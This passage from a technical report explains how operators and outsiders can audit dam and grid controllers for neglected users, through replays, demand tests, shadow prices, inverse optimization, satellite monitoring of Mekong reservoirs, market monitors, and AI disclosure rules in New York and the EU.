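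Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, which compares policies for the Red River. They used EMODPS to design policies that had the same information as the Vietnamese government's if-then rules, and the new policies did better on every objective. In a talk on this work, *conflict coordination control*, Reed describes simulations of 100,000 years in which the official rules failed to protect Hanoi even from a 100-year flood. But the objectives covered only power, water supply and floods, so a fishing village could still be worse off under the new policies.

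A replay also depends on how well the simulator represents the other dams on the river. *Coordination and control* (Rougé, Reed and colleagues, 2021) simulated the Upper Snake River basin in the western United States, which has 128 sizeable reservoirs. Each simulated reservoir had its own release rule, which did not depend on the state of the others, as is usual in large river models. The simulations produced shortages and floods that the real operators had avoided.

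In all 400 simulations, the American Falls reservoir ran empty in the dry summer of 2012. The real reservoir kept some water because operators at Palisades, upstream, released over half a billion cubic metres more than the simulated dam did. In the spring of 2011, operators made room for melting snow in advance and kept the flow out of Palisades below 700 cubic metres a second. The simulated flow peaked about 900 cubic metres a second higher in nearly every run. Rougé and colleagues corrected these errors by adding basic coordination between reservoirs to a simpler model.

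If an operator used such a simulator to represent the old way of running the river, almost any new controller would look good, because the reference would include disasters that never happened. To check for this, the operator can run the recorded releases through the simulator and compare the results with river gauges and delivery records. If the reference is a rule that people were supposed to follow, the operator should also compare the rule with what people actually released.

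Errors that affect both runs equally cancel when the operator subtracts one from the other, but an error in how the simulator handles empty reservoirs may affect only the policy that empties them. *Uncertainty decomposition to understand the influence of water systems* presents a method for separating a simulator's errors from climate uncertainty and applies it to reservoirs in California.

A replay normally keeps the users' behaviour fixed as well, so it would miss a response like the Kansas farmers' switch to thirstier crops.

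### Change one user's demand

If a controller takes a user's interests into account, its decisions should usually change when that user's needs do. Suppose a controller in the two-region example maximizes the sum of both regions' gains, and every unit of water becomes worth $1 million more to the downstream region. The best split moves from 50 for each region to 45 upstream and 55 downstream. A controller that served only the upstream region would not change its decision.

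The operator has to decide whether to test a finished policy or repeat the search that produced it. Sari's Nile policies, for example, don't observe demand. If Egypt's demand rose, a finished policy would release the same amount of water, even though the search had included Egypt's shortages as an objective. To see whether that objective affects the policy, the operator has to change the demand in the simulator and search again. Two searches can also produce different policies by chance, so the operator should run several searches at each level of demand.

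Quinn and colleagues' 2019 study looked at what finished policies respond to. For each time of year, they measured how strongly the releases depended on each piece of information, a method called time-varying sensitivity analysis. Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a training page based on the same river, teaches a version that divides up the variance of the releases. If the inputs vary independently, the share due to input i on day t is roughly

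sᵢ²vᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ²vⱼ

where sᵢ is the change in the release when input i rises by one unit, and vᵢ is the variance of that input on that day across many simulated years. Suppose a release rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of storage and by 2 for each extra unit of inflow. In the dry season, storage has a standard deviation of 10 and inflow of 1, so storage accounts for 25/29, or 86 percent, of the variance. In the flood season, the standard deviation of inflow rises to 5, and inflow accounts for 80 percent. The policy is the same in both seasons, but an operator who tested it only in the dry season would think that it hardly used inflow.

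On the Red River, these sensitivities differed a lot between policies, depending on how each traded off the objectives. An operator could therefore use them to spot a policy that stops responding to information about a user just when that user is at risk.

A controller's response to a user's conditions doesn't prove that it protects the user. A dam's controller might respond to the water level in a town just downstream to prevent floods there, or because high water below the dam reduces the power its turbines produce. The operator should record which way the release changes and whether the user ends up better off.

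A lack of response can be misleading too. Rougé and colleagues varied each of the seven settings in their release rules by up to 10 percent at all the reservoirs at once. One reservoir, Minidoka, holds 123 million cubic metres and lies below three others that together hold 4.7 billion. From May to October, Minidoka's releases responded strongly to a setting for the irrigation season that its own rule doesn't contain, so the response must have come from the reservoirs upstream.

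If farms near Minidoka needed more water and its releases didn't change, the cause might be the upstream dams, which largely determine how much water Minidoka releases. The operator would have to repeat the test on the upstream controllers. Rougé and colleagues changed the settings everywhere at once, so their results don't show exactly how much influence Minidoka's own rule has.

### Read the shadow prices

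A shadow price is the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit, such as letting a full power line carry one more unit of power. Conventional dispatch software can calculate these prices along with the dispatch. A high price is a warning when the constraint protects a user. For example, a high shadow price on a minimum flow for fish means that the controller would cut the flow if the rule allowed it, and that only the rule protects the fish.

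The shadow price includes only gains that are in the objective. Suppose the controller in the two-region example serves only the upstream region but must let 20 units pass. The shadow price of this rule is 2 because upstream would gain about 2 from keeping one more unit. Downstream would lose about 8, but the price leaves this out. An operator who used the price to decide whether to keep the rule would therefore count upstream's loss from the rule but miss downstream's gain, which is about four times as large.

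Shadow prices also don't show who receives the gain. In the triangle of power lines, the $120 an hour saved by one more megawatt of capacity goes entirely to the grid operators as congestion income. Customers in B get none of it, because their price stays at $60 until the line stops being a bottleneck.

A constraint has a shadow price of zero whenever it isn't limiting the controller, so a yearly average can hide a constraint that matters only in August. A neural network that chooses water releases doesn't normally produce shadow prices. The operator can estimate one by loosening the constraint slightly, retraining the controller and comparing the scores, but random differences between training runs may be larger than the effect.

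### Infer the weights

An operator can often read the weights in the controller's code, but constraints and errors can make its decisions quite different from what those weights suggest. A policy chosen from a Pareto set may have no written weights. The operator can instead work backwards from the decisions to the implied weights, the ones that would make those decisions optimal.

Suppose a controller in the two-region example gives upstream 80 units and downstream 20. If it maximizes a weighted sum, it chooses x, the water for upstream, to maximize

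w_U B(x) + w_D B(100 − x)

At the best x, moving a little water from one region to the other can't improve the score, so

w_U B′(x) = w_D B′(100 − x)

The value of one more unit, B′(x) = 10 − 0.1x, is 2 for upstream at 80 units and 8 for downstream at 20. The equation becomes 2w_U = 8w_D, so w_U/w_D = 4. The controller acts as if a dollar of gain upstream were worth four dollars of gain downstream.

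This test is a small case of inverse optimization, which means inferring an optimization problem from the decisions that solve it. When the decisions form a sequence, as they do at a dam, researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain the whole policy.

Many different weights may explain the same decision. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) defines the set of all parameters that would make an observed decision optimal. In the two-region example, this set contains only one ratio of weights, because the value of water falls smoothly as a region gets more. In the earlier example where A gains 3 per unit and B gains 1, giving A everything is optimal whenever A's weight is more than a third of B's. That decision could therefore come from a controller that favours A or from one that gives B's gains more than twice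 the weight of A's.

Implied weights also depend on units because they come from a weighted sum. Shilov and colleagues reserve this method for users whose changes in cost can be compared. A ratio of four to one therefore applies to dollars, and may not describe the regions' welfare if one of them is much poorer.

### When other explanations fit

*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) notes that inverse optimization can recover the objective, the constraints or both. This complicates an audit, because a constraint can produce the same decision as a weight in the objective, and so can a wrong forecast or demand estimate. The table lists five controllers that all divide 100 units into 80 upstream and 20 downstream.

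| Controller | Split of 100 units | Split of 120 units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights upstream four to one | 80 and 20 | 84 and 36 |
| Weights both equally but must give upstream at least 80 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 40 |
| Weights both equally but forecasts 60% too much water | 80 and 20 | 96 and 24 |
| Weights both equally but underestimates downstream's demand | 80 and 20 | 90 and 30 |
| Ignores downstream but must let 20 units pass | 80 and 20 | 100 and 20 |

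The controller with the bad forecast predicts 160 units and allocates half of them, 80, upstream. Only 100 arrive, so downstream gets the remaining 20. The controller with the wrong demand estimate values the first unit downstream at 4, when it is really worth 10. With 20 units downstream, it values another unit there at 2, the same as upstream.

The algebra gives a ratio of four to one for all five controllers, but only one has those weights. Three treat the regions equally, and one gives downstream no weight. The remedies also differ, since better forecasts would fix the third controller but would not help the last.

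Giving the controllers 120 units to divide tells them apart, because each chooses a different split. An operator with a simulator can run that test in minutes, or remove a constraint or supply a perfect forecast to see whether the decision changes. Outsiders without access have to wait for years in which the flows differ.

Real decisions are noisier than this, and there may be no single set of weights that fits them all. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) describes the aim as finding an objective that accurately predicts how the decision-maker will respond to new conditions. An auditor would therefore infer the weights from some years of decisions and test them on other years.

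Researchers can also test whether forecasts explain past decisions. *Inferring and Simulating Forecast Use in Reservoir Control Policies* fits three kinds of policy to the historical releases of 314 US reservoirs. One uses only storage and the time of year, one adds a one-week forecast, and one adds a forecast whose length varies through the year. If adding forecasts makes a policy match a reservoir's releases much better, an analyst who left them out could mistake a release before a storm for a lack of concern about drought.

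### What Lake Como's releases imply

The most detailed attempt to infer a real operator's weights is for Lake Como. Storing snowmelt there helps farms downstream in summer, but it raises the lake's level and makes floods more likely in the city of Como. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) used daily records of the lake's level, inflow and releases from 1946 to 2010.

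They first fitted a simple release rule to the records, using the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the day's water demand and the releases of the previous two days. They then estimated how a small change in each number in the rule would affect three objectives: avoiding floods, meeting demand and avoiding drought. Finally, they looked for weights at which these effects come closest to cancelling out, so that no small change would improve the weighted total. This is the same condition as in the two-region example, where a gain of 2 upstream cancels a loss of 8 downstream at weights of four to one.

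The weights in each row add up to 1. Likmeta and colleagues also let the method divide the record into periods with different weights. The rows show the last three of the five periods.

| Period | Avoiding floods | Meeting demand | Avoiding drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2010 as a whole | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.06 |
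| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The changes match the lake's history, which includes its highest recorded flood in 1987 and severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. A flood or drought could well change an operator's priorities. In *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems*, Mason, Giuliani and colleagues model such shifts with software agents. Each agent pursues one objective, and the agents periodically negotiate a compromise. Each agent's attitude in the negotiation depends on how well the system has performed recently.

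The extreme weights are harder to believe. An operator who gave floods a weight of zero would let the lake rise into the city to save a little water for farms. More likely, the lake was seldom high enough in the dry years to show how much the operator still cared about floods. Likmeta and colleagues warn that a poor choice of objectives usually puts all the weight on one objective. As printed, their flood and drought formulas depend only on the size of the release, not on the lake level. The flood formula penalizes small releases and the drought formula penalizes large ones, so a change in the amount of water available could look like a change in what the operator wanted.

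Likmeta and colleagues can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows the operator's true weights. The best check is a comparison with an earlier set of Pareto-optimal policies for the lake. The historical releases came close to that set. They controlled floods very well but left large water shortages, which fits the overall weight of 0.47 on floods. This supports the ranking for the whole record but not the exact weights for each period. The researchers also needed expert knowledge of the lake to settle on five periods.

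In *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) inferred the trade-off between floods and water supply at Lake Como and used it as the objective for a new policy. They report that this policy closely reproduces the observed behaviour of the lake. This makes the inferred trade-off useful for prediction, but it doesn't prove that the operator had those preferences, since all five controllers in the table above would reproduce the 80–20 split perfectly.

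An operator can test the method's accuracy more strongly by starting with a controller whose weights are known. Likmeta and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Mason, in which an inverse-reinforcement-learning method correctly identified the trade-off behind a simulated policy. An operator can do the same before an audit by training a few controllers with different weights and checking whether the method recovers those weights. If it can't, the operator has little reason to trust its results for the controller in service.

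### A worked audit

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water in nine years out of ten and 50 units in the tenth, and nobody can store water between years. An upstream and a downstream district each have the benefit function from the two-region example. A fishery lies between their intakes and needs a flow of 20 units. All the downstream district's water flows past the fishery.

The controller maximizes the sum of the two districts' gains, but it must give the upstream district at least 40 units. It therefore gives each district 50 of the 100 units in a normal year, and gives upstream 40 of the 50 units and downstream 10 in a dry one. The reference policy is the old rule, which gave upstream 60 units in a normal year and 20 in a dry one. Gains and losses are in millions of dollars.

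| Test | Upstream district | Downstream district | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the objective | Yes, weight 1 | Yes, weight 1 | No |
| Protected by a constraint | Yes, 40 units | No | No |
| Change from the old rule, normal year | −45 | +55 | Needs met under both |
| Change from the old rule, dry year | +140 | −160 | Now 10 units short |
| Average change over ten years | −26.5 | +33.5 | 1 unit short |
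| Extra water when its demand rises, normal year | 5 units | 5 units | 0 |
| Extra water when its demand rises, dry year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of lowering the 40-unit minimum by 1, dry year | −6 | +9 | 1 more unit |
| Implied weight, normal year | 1 | 1 | None visible |
| Implied weight, dry year | 1.5 | 1 | None visible |

The demand test raises the value each district places on every unit by $1 million, one district at a time, and raises the fishery's need from 20 to 60 units. In a dry year, the shadow price of the minimum is 3, which is downstream's gain of 9 minus upstream's loss of 6.

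In the dry year, the 40-unit minimum decides the split, even though the implied weights suggest that the controller favours upstream by 1.5 to 1. The written weights are equal, and in a dry year the controller doesn't respond to higher demand from either district. An operator who looked only at the ten-year average would miss the downstream district's dry-year loss of 160 and conclude that the new controller favours that district.

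If the operator doubled the downstream district's weight, the change would help the district only in normal years, when it needs help least. Its allocation would rise from 50 to 60 units in a normal year but stay at 10 in a dry year.

Without the minimum, the controller would give each district 25 units in a dry year. Whether the operator can remove the minimum depends on where it came from. If an engineer copied the number from an old manual, the operator can ask whoever has authority over the river to change it. If the minimum is a legal right, the downstream district could buy the 15 units from the upstream district. Upstream would lose about 101 by giving them up and downstream would gain about 124, so a sale could benefit both.

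The fishery would benefit from either solution, since 25 units would flow past it. But nothing in the controller's objective protects it yet, and in a year with only 30 units, an equal split would leave it with 15. The fishery needs its own term in the objective or a minimum flow.

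## What can outsiders check, and what must operators disclose?

Most of these tests require access to the controller, which people downstream rarely have. They can measure the water that reaches them and use satellite data to estimate how much an operator is holding back. Regulators can also demand records. The examples below cover dams and power markets that people run with conventional software, then new rules on AI that have barely begun to apply.

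### Measuring a reservoir from space

The Mekong flows through China, where it is called the Lancang, before it reaches five countries in Southeast Asia. China has built 11 dams on the main river. Their reservoirs can hold about 42 billion cubic metres, or 55 percent of the average yearly flow at Chiang Saen, a gauge in northern Thailand. According to the Stimson Center's *New Evidence*, an analysis by a Washington research institute, China treats data on the river's flow and the dams' operation as a state secret. Without that data, a Thai farmer who saw the river fall couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of rain or a dam filling its reservoir.

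In *Satellite observations reveal 13 years of reservoir filling strategies, operating rules*, Vu, Dang and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the storage of the ten largest reservoirs from 2008 to 2020. They started with an elevation map that a space shuttle mission made in 2000, before nine of the ten existed, so it shows valley floors that are now under water. For each water level, they counted the map squares at or below it to get the reservoir's area, then added up the volume metre by metre.

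Suppose a reservoir covers 100 square kilometres when the water is 600 metres above sea level and 104 square kilometres at 601 metres. The layer between those levels holds about 102 million cubic metres. Anyone who can see the shoreline can therefore estimate the storage.

Clouds often hide the shoreline in the rainy season, and only 26 percent of the 3,004 satellite images were usable at first. Vu and colleagues used the clear images to divide each reservoir into 50 zones by how often they were under water. If a cloudy image shows water in a zone that rarely floods, the zones that flood more often must be under water too. This raised the usable share to 82 percent. Where radar satellites had also measured the water level, the two methods gave very similar results.

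Vu and colleagues estimated releases by rearranging the mass balance from the start of this reference, so that release equals inflow minus evaporation minus the increase in storage. If the example reservoir falls from 601 to 600 metres in a month with a net inflow of 300 million cubic metres, it must have released 402 million. Because the satellites don't measure inflow, they simulated it from rainfall and temperature, and any error in the simulated inflow produces an equal error in the estimated release.

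The Mekong Dam Monitor, a public website that the Stimson Center runs with the company Eyes on Earth, estimates reservoir levels from radar images that penetrate clouds. The Stimson Center's *Methods and Processes* gives the estimates as accurate to within about one metre, based on a comparison with a dam in Laos that publishes daily readings. In the example reservoir, an estimate that is a metre too high one week and a metre too low the next would show about 200 million cubic metres of water leaving when none did. Such estimates are much better for showing how a dam operates over a season than how much water it released on a given day.

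Outside monitoring can still provide timely warnings. On May 28, 2021, the Mekong Dam Monitor detected that releases from Jinghong, the Chinese dam furthest downstream, had suddenly dropped, changing the river's level by 1.3 metres. According to the Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong*, the monitor's alert gave communities about 48 hours to prepare, and Thailand's water authorities issued their own alert about five hours later. By 2024, the monitor covered 60 dams, according to the Stimson Center's *Mekong Dam Monitor 2024 Progress Report*, but governments were still hesitant to share data officially.

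### The argument over the 2019 drought

In 2019, the lower Mekong fell to some of its lowest levels on record. Basist and Williams (2020), in *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin*, tried to estimate what the river would have done without the dams. They didn't measure the reservoirs. They used a satellite index of how wet the land surface was upstream, and compared it with the river's height at Chiang Saen from 1997 to 2001, when the dams were still small. The best fit was

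height = 0.921 + 0.554W + 0.954W²

where W is the wetness index and the height is in metres. The squared term is there because dry soil absorbs water, while wet soil lets more of it run off. If W is 2, the formula predicts a height of 5.85 metres. A gauge reading of 4.85 metres would then mean that a metre of river was missing.

The formula explained 89 percent of the variation in the calibration years, with a typical error of 0.67 metres. Applied to 1992–2019, it gave a total of 126.44 metres of missing river height. This total is the sum of the gaps from about 333 months, so the average monthly gap was 38 centimetres. For 2019, Basist and Williams concluded that the upper basin had produced more water than usual and that the dams had severely restricted wet-season flow. The Chinese government rejected this and said the Lancang was also in drought, according to Mongabay's *China held water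 back from drought-stricken Mekong countries, report says* (2020).

Fallon and Kallio (2020), in *Are China's dams on the Mekong causing downstream drought?*, objected that river height does not measure water volume. An extra metre usually adds much more water when the river is high than when it is low, so the 126 metres can't be converted into a volume held back. They also criticized the lack of open peer review for this use of the index.

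Fallon and Kallio did their own check using 26 public datasets on runoff. In an average wet season, about 44 billion cubic metres of water runs off the land above Jinghong, but the dams can store and release only 26 to 27 billion. The dams therefore could not have held back a whole average wet season's runoff, contrary to some commentary on the study, and Fallon and Kallio inferred that the upper basin had probably been dry too. They agreed that China could have eased the drought by releasing more water, though it would have lost some electricity. The Mekong River Commission, which represents four of the downstream countries, also attributed the drought mainly to low rainfall, according to NARDT's *Understanding the Mekong River's hydrological conditions* (2020).

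The critics were right about the model, which showed more water missing than the dams could hold. Eyes on Earth traced the problem to satellites whose morning passes had become earlier over time, which distorted the wetness readings. The company now uses only afternoon readings. The Stimson Center reports that, with this correction, the water held back in the wet season roughly equals the extra water released in the dry season. The 126-metre total should therefore no longer be used.

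The Stimson Center says the correction reinforced its main finding, but the claim about rainfall changed. In a later account of the monitor's first year, the center says that the natural flow would have been unusually low in the wet seasons of 2019 to 2021, and that the dams made the shortage much worse.

Vu and colleagues' separate method supports that version. Rainfall in the upper basin was below average in the 2019 wet season, especially in May and June. But the dams in China kept filling, and in October they held back about 46 percent of the water that would naturally have passed Chiang Saen.

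Their longer record shows how the dams changed the river. Operators filled each of the two largest reservoirs, Xiaowan and Nuozhadu, in about two years, keeping 15 to 17 percent of each year's inflow at Xiaowan and 23 percent at Nuozhadu. The river's average yearly peak at Chiang Saen was 45 percent lower in 2013–2020 than in 1990–2008, and its average yearly low was 57 percent higher. China is planning ten more dams, and downstream countries could use these filling rates to prepare for the next dam.

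Higher flow in the dry season can help irrigation, but it can also do damage. According to the Stimson Center, a sudden release in December 2013 came without warning and flooded part of Thailand's Chiang Rai province for ten days. A monthly record of storage wouldn't show how suddenly the water came.

### Why flows don't reveal motives

The Mekong estimates can show how much a dam changed the river compared with its natural flow, but not why. The same problem arose in the earlier table, where five controllers all divided 100 units of water 80–20. For the Mekong dams, outsiders can't run the extra tests needed to find the reason.

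An operator would store water in the wet season and release it in the dry season whether it wanted to earn as much as possible from electricity or to reduce floods and raise low flows for the neighbours. Basist and Williams note that China's government has pledged to use the dams to even out the river's flow.

The Stimson Center changed its explanation for the dam releases. In April 2020, its researchers suggested that Chinese officials see water as a national possession to use or sell before sharing it. An editor's note later attributed the same releases to profit. Electricity prices in eastern China are much higher in the dry season, new power lines had opened, and 2019 was the first year in which all 11 dams operated together. The profit explanation is more convincing, but the evidence for it comes from prices and power lines, and the river's flow is consistent with both explanations.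 In the Stimson Center's *Discussing China's Dams on the Mekong*, Brian Eyler, one of the researchers, said "we can only speculate" about the operators' motives.

Even apparent help can be ambiguous. China announced emergency releases during the 2016 drought, but Vu and colleagues point out that the releases came in the half of the year when the dams normally release water.

Outsiders can test whether the dams' releases respond to conditions downstream. Vu and colleagues found that the 2019–2020 drought barely changed the dams' yearly pattern. That matters to a Thai farmer whatever the reason, and it lets downstream governments ask for something specific, such as a rule that the dams store less water in a dry year, without first having to prove bad faith.

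### Monitors who can see the records

Federal rules require each regional power market in the United States to have a monitor, an institution that the Mekong lacks. The monitor can see the confidential bids, plant costs, line limits and dispatch results, so it can recalculate what the dispatch should have been and look for the cause of any difference.

One task is to find sellers who can exploit a bottleneck. Suppose the line into a town is full, and the town needs another 100 megawatts from local plants. Four owners can supply 60, 50, 40 and 30 megawatts. The town could do without any one of them, but without the three largest it would have only 30 megawatts, so those three could raise prices together. PJM applies a test of this kind and caps the bids of owners who fail it at their plants' costs. An outsider who saw only the high price couldn't tell whether the bottleneck or the bids caused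 it.

Monitors can also uncover schemes that technically comply with the rules. California's monitor flagged unusual bids from the bank JPMorgan, which had collected payments meant to cover power plants' running costs. In 2013 the bank paid $410 million to settle the federal case, without admitting or denying a violation.

Outside monitors can also review the operator's own decisions. After the February 2021 blackouts in Texas, the state's market monitor, Potomac Economics, found that the grid operator, ERCOT, had kept prices at the $9,000 limit for more than a day after it stopped ordering power cuts. The monitor estimated that this added billions of dollars in costs. It could only recommend correcting the prices, and the state regulator refused.

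The monitor also has to be independent of the operator. PJM's monitor used to be a department within PJM. In 2007, the department's head told federal regulators that managers had interfered with its work, and since 2008 a separate company has done the monitoring.

A market monitor judges the dispatch by the market's own rules and objective. It has no reason to object if a hydropower plant strands fish while following a perfectly competitive price, or if a power cut falls on one poor neighbourhood for three days. A river monitor on this model would need a wider mandate that includes reporting each user's losses.

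### New York asks what AI utilities use

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, by November 16. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures for AI, which the commission will compare with accepted standards. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities must report twice a year.

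The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition covers a forecast that a human dispatcher follows, and perhaps some conventional optimization software. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding faulty equipment. None of these uses directly determines who gets power. The order probably doesn't cover the state's main dispatch, because a separate, federally regulated grid operator runs it.

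A customer could learn from an inventory, for example, that a utility uses AI to plan repairs after a storm, but not necessarily whether the software minimizes the number of customers without power or the longest wait. The earlier example of a town and two villages shows how much that choice can matter.

Utilities may also lack the records to answer such questions. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, a regulator who asks about last winter's decisions will get little more than a description of the software.

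### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must keep a technical file that states, among other things, what the system is designed to optimize. The system must also record events automatically, and the developer and the operator must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

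Many controllers may fall outside this class. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and data-centre fire alarms. A controller that divides a river between two irrigation districts is necessary for the system to function and may not protect anyone's safety. A seasonal flood curve that engineers wrote by hand isn't AI under the Act, although it can shift the same burdens from one group to another.

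For controllers that do qualify, the Act gives affected people fewer safeguards than in other high-risk areas. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from the requirement that public bodies and private providers of public services assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. That assessment must include which groups of people the system is likely to affect, which resembles the list of users an operator needs for an audit. The right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes critical infrastructure, and developers register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database.

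The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, a system already in use on the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Dam and grid operators keep their software for a long time, so many existing controllers could remain exempt for years.

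### What a downstream user would need

A district that suspects an upstream controller of ignoring it needs four kinds of record. The table compares them with the two sets of rules.

| Record | New York order | EU AI Act, if the controller is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Description of each use | In the technical file, which authorities can request |
| Constraints | Not specifically required | Partly in the technical file |
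| Decision logs | Not specifically required | At least six months, available to authorities |
| Gains and losses of each user | Not required | Known risks to health, safety and rights, but no running account |

Neither set of rules gives the records to the district itself. The six-month minimum is also too short for auditing how a river is managed. Filling a reservoir in summer may cause a shortage the following spring, and an auditor comparing wet and dry years may need a decade of logs.

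A useful log entry for a dam would record the storage, the measured inflow, the forecast and estimated demands at the time, the release, any constraint that limited it, the software version, and whether a person overrode the controller. With these details, the objective, and the full list of constraints, outsiders could tell apart the five controllers that all gave upstream 80 of 100 units.

The software version is especially important when the controller is learned, because an auditor can't tell from a log of inputs and water releases how a neural network got from one to the other. If the operator keeps the old version, the auditor can still run tests on it.

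The record of gains and losses takes the most work, because someone has to choose a baseline and a measure of harm for each user. An operator could start with quantities that meters already record, such as the water each district requested and received, or the hours each neighbourhood spent without power. It could report the figures for dry years and severe storms separately.

### Objections to disclosure

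Operators can reasonably object that an attacker could use the details. For example, a list of the lines closest to their limits would show which ones to target. In the United States, federal rules already restrict access to such information, and people with a legitimate need for it can sign a confidentiality agreement. Disclosing the objective is rarely as risky. Knowing that a dam gives irrigation twice the weight of recreation, for instance, is unlikely to help an attacker.

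The case for commercial secrecy is stronger on power grids, where a rival who knew the value of a company's stored water could use it to bid against the company. US markets publish bids after a delay of some months, with the sellers' names removed, while the market monitor sees everything immediately. A river commission could do the same with release logs, but flood warnings require it to announce planned releases in advance, even if the reasons come later.

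Some operators also worry that users who know the formula will manipulate it. This is a risk when the formula depends on users' own reports instead of metered data, but keeping the formula secret mostly helps users who have contacts inside the operator.

An operator could also alter confidential logs before an audit. Operators can guard against this cheaply by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that will no longer match the file if anyone edits it. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents. It also can't prove that the entries were true when the operator made them, so the auditor still has to compare the entries with readings from river gauges and customers' meters.

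Secrecy about a dam often protects less than the operator thinks, because outsiders can detect a large release at a downstream gauge within hours or days and track storage by satellite. They can't see the objective, the constraints or the forecasts, but those are mostly less sensitive than a map of the grid's weak points.

No regulator can order a foreign government to disclose information, so disclosure on an international river depends on agreement. Chi Tue (2026) reports in *Ký kết chia sẻ dữ liệu thủy văn sông Mekong* that on November 19, 2026, China and the five other Mekong countries signed a memorandum on sharing hydrological information. Vietnam and China co-chaired the meeting in Hanoi, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Hợp tác Mekong* (2026). The memorandum's value to a farmer in Thailand will depend on whether the shared information includes storage and planned releases or only rainfall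 and river levels. If it includes storage, downstream countries can check the figures against radar images, since a reservoir reported to have dropped by ten metres should have a smaller outline on the next image.
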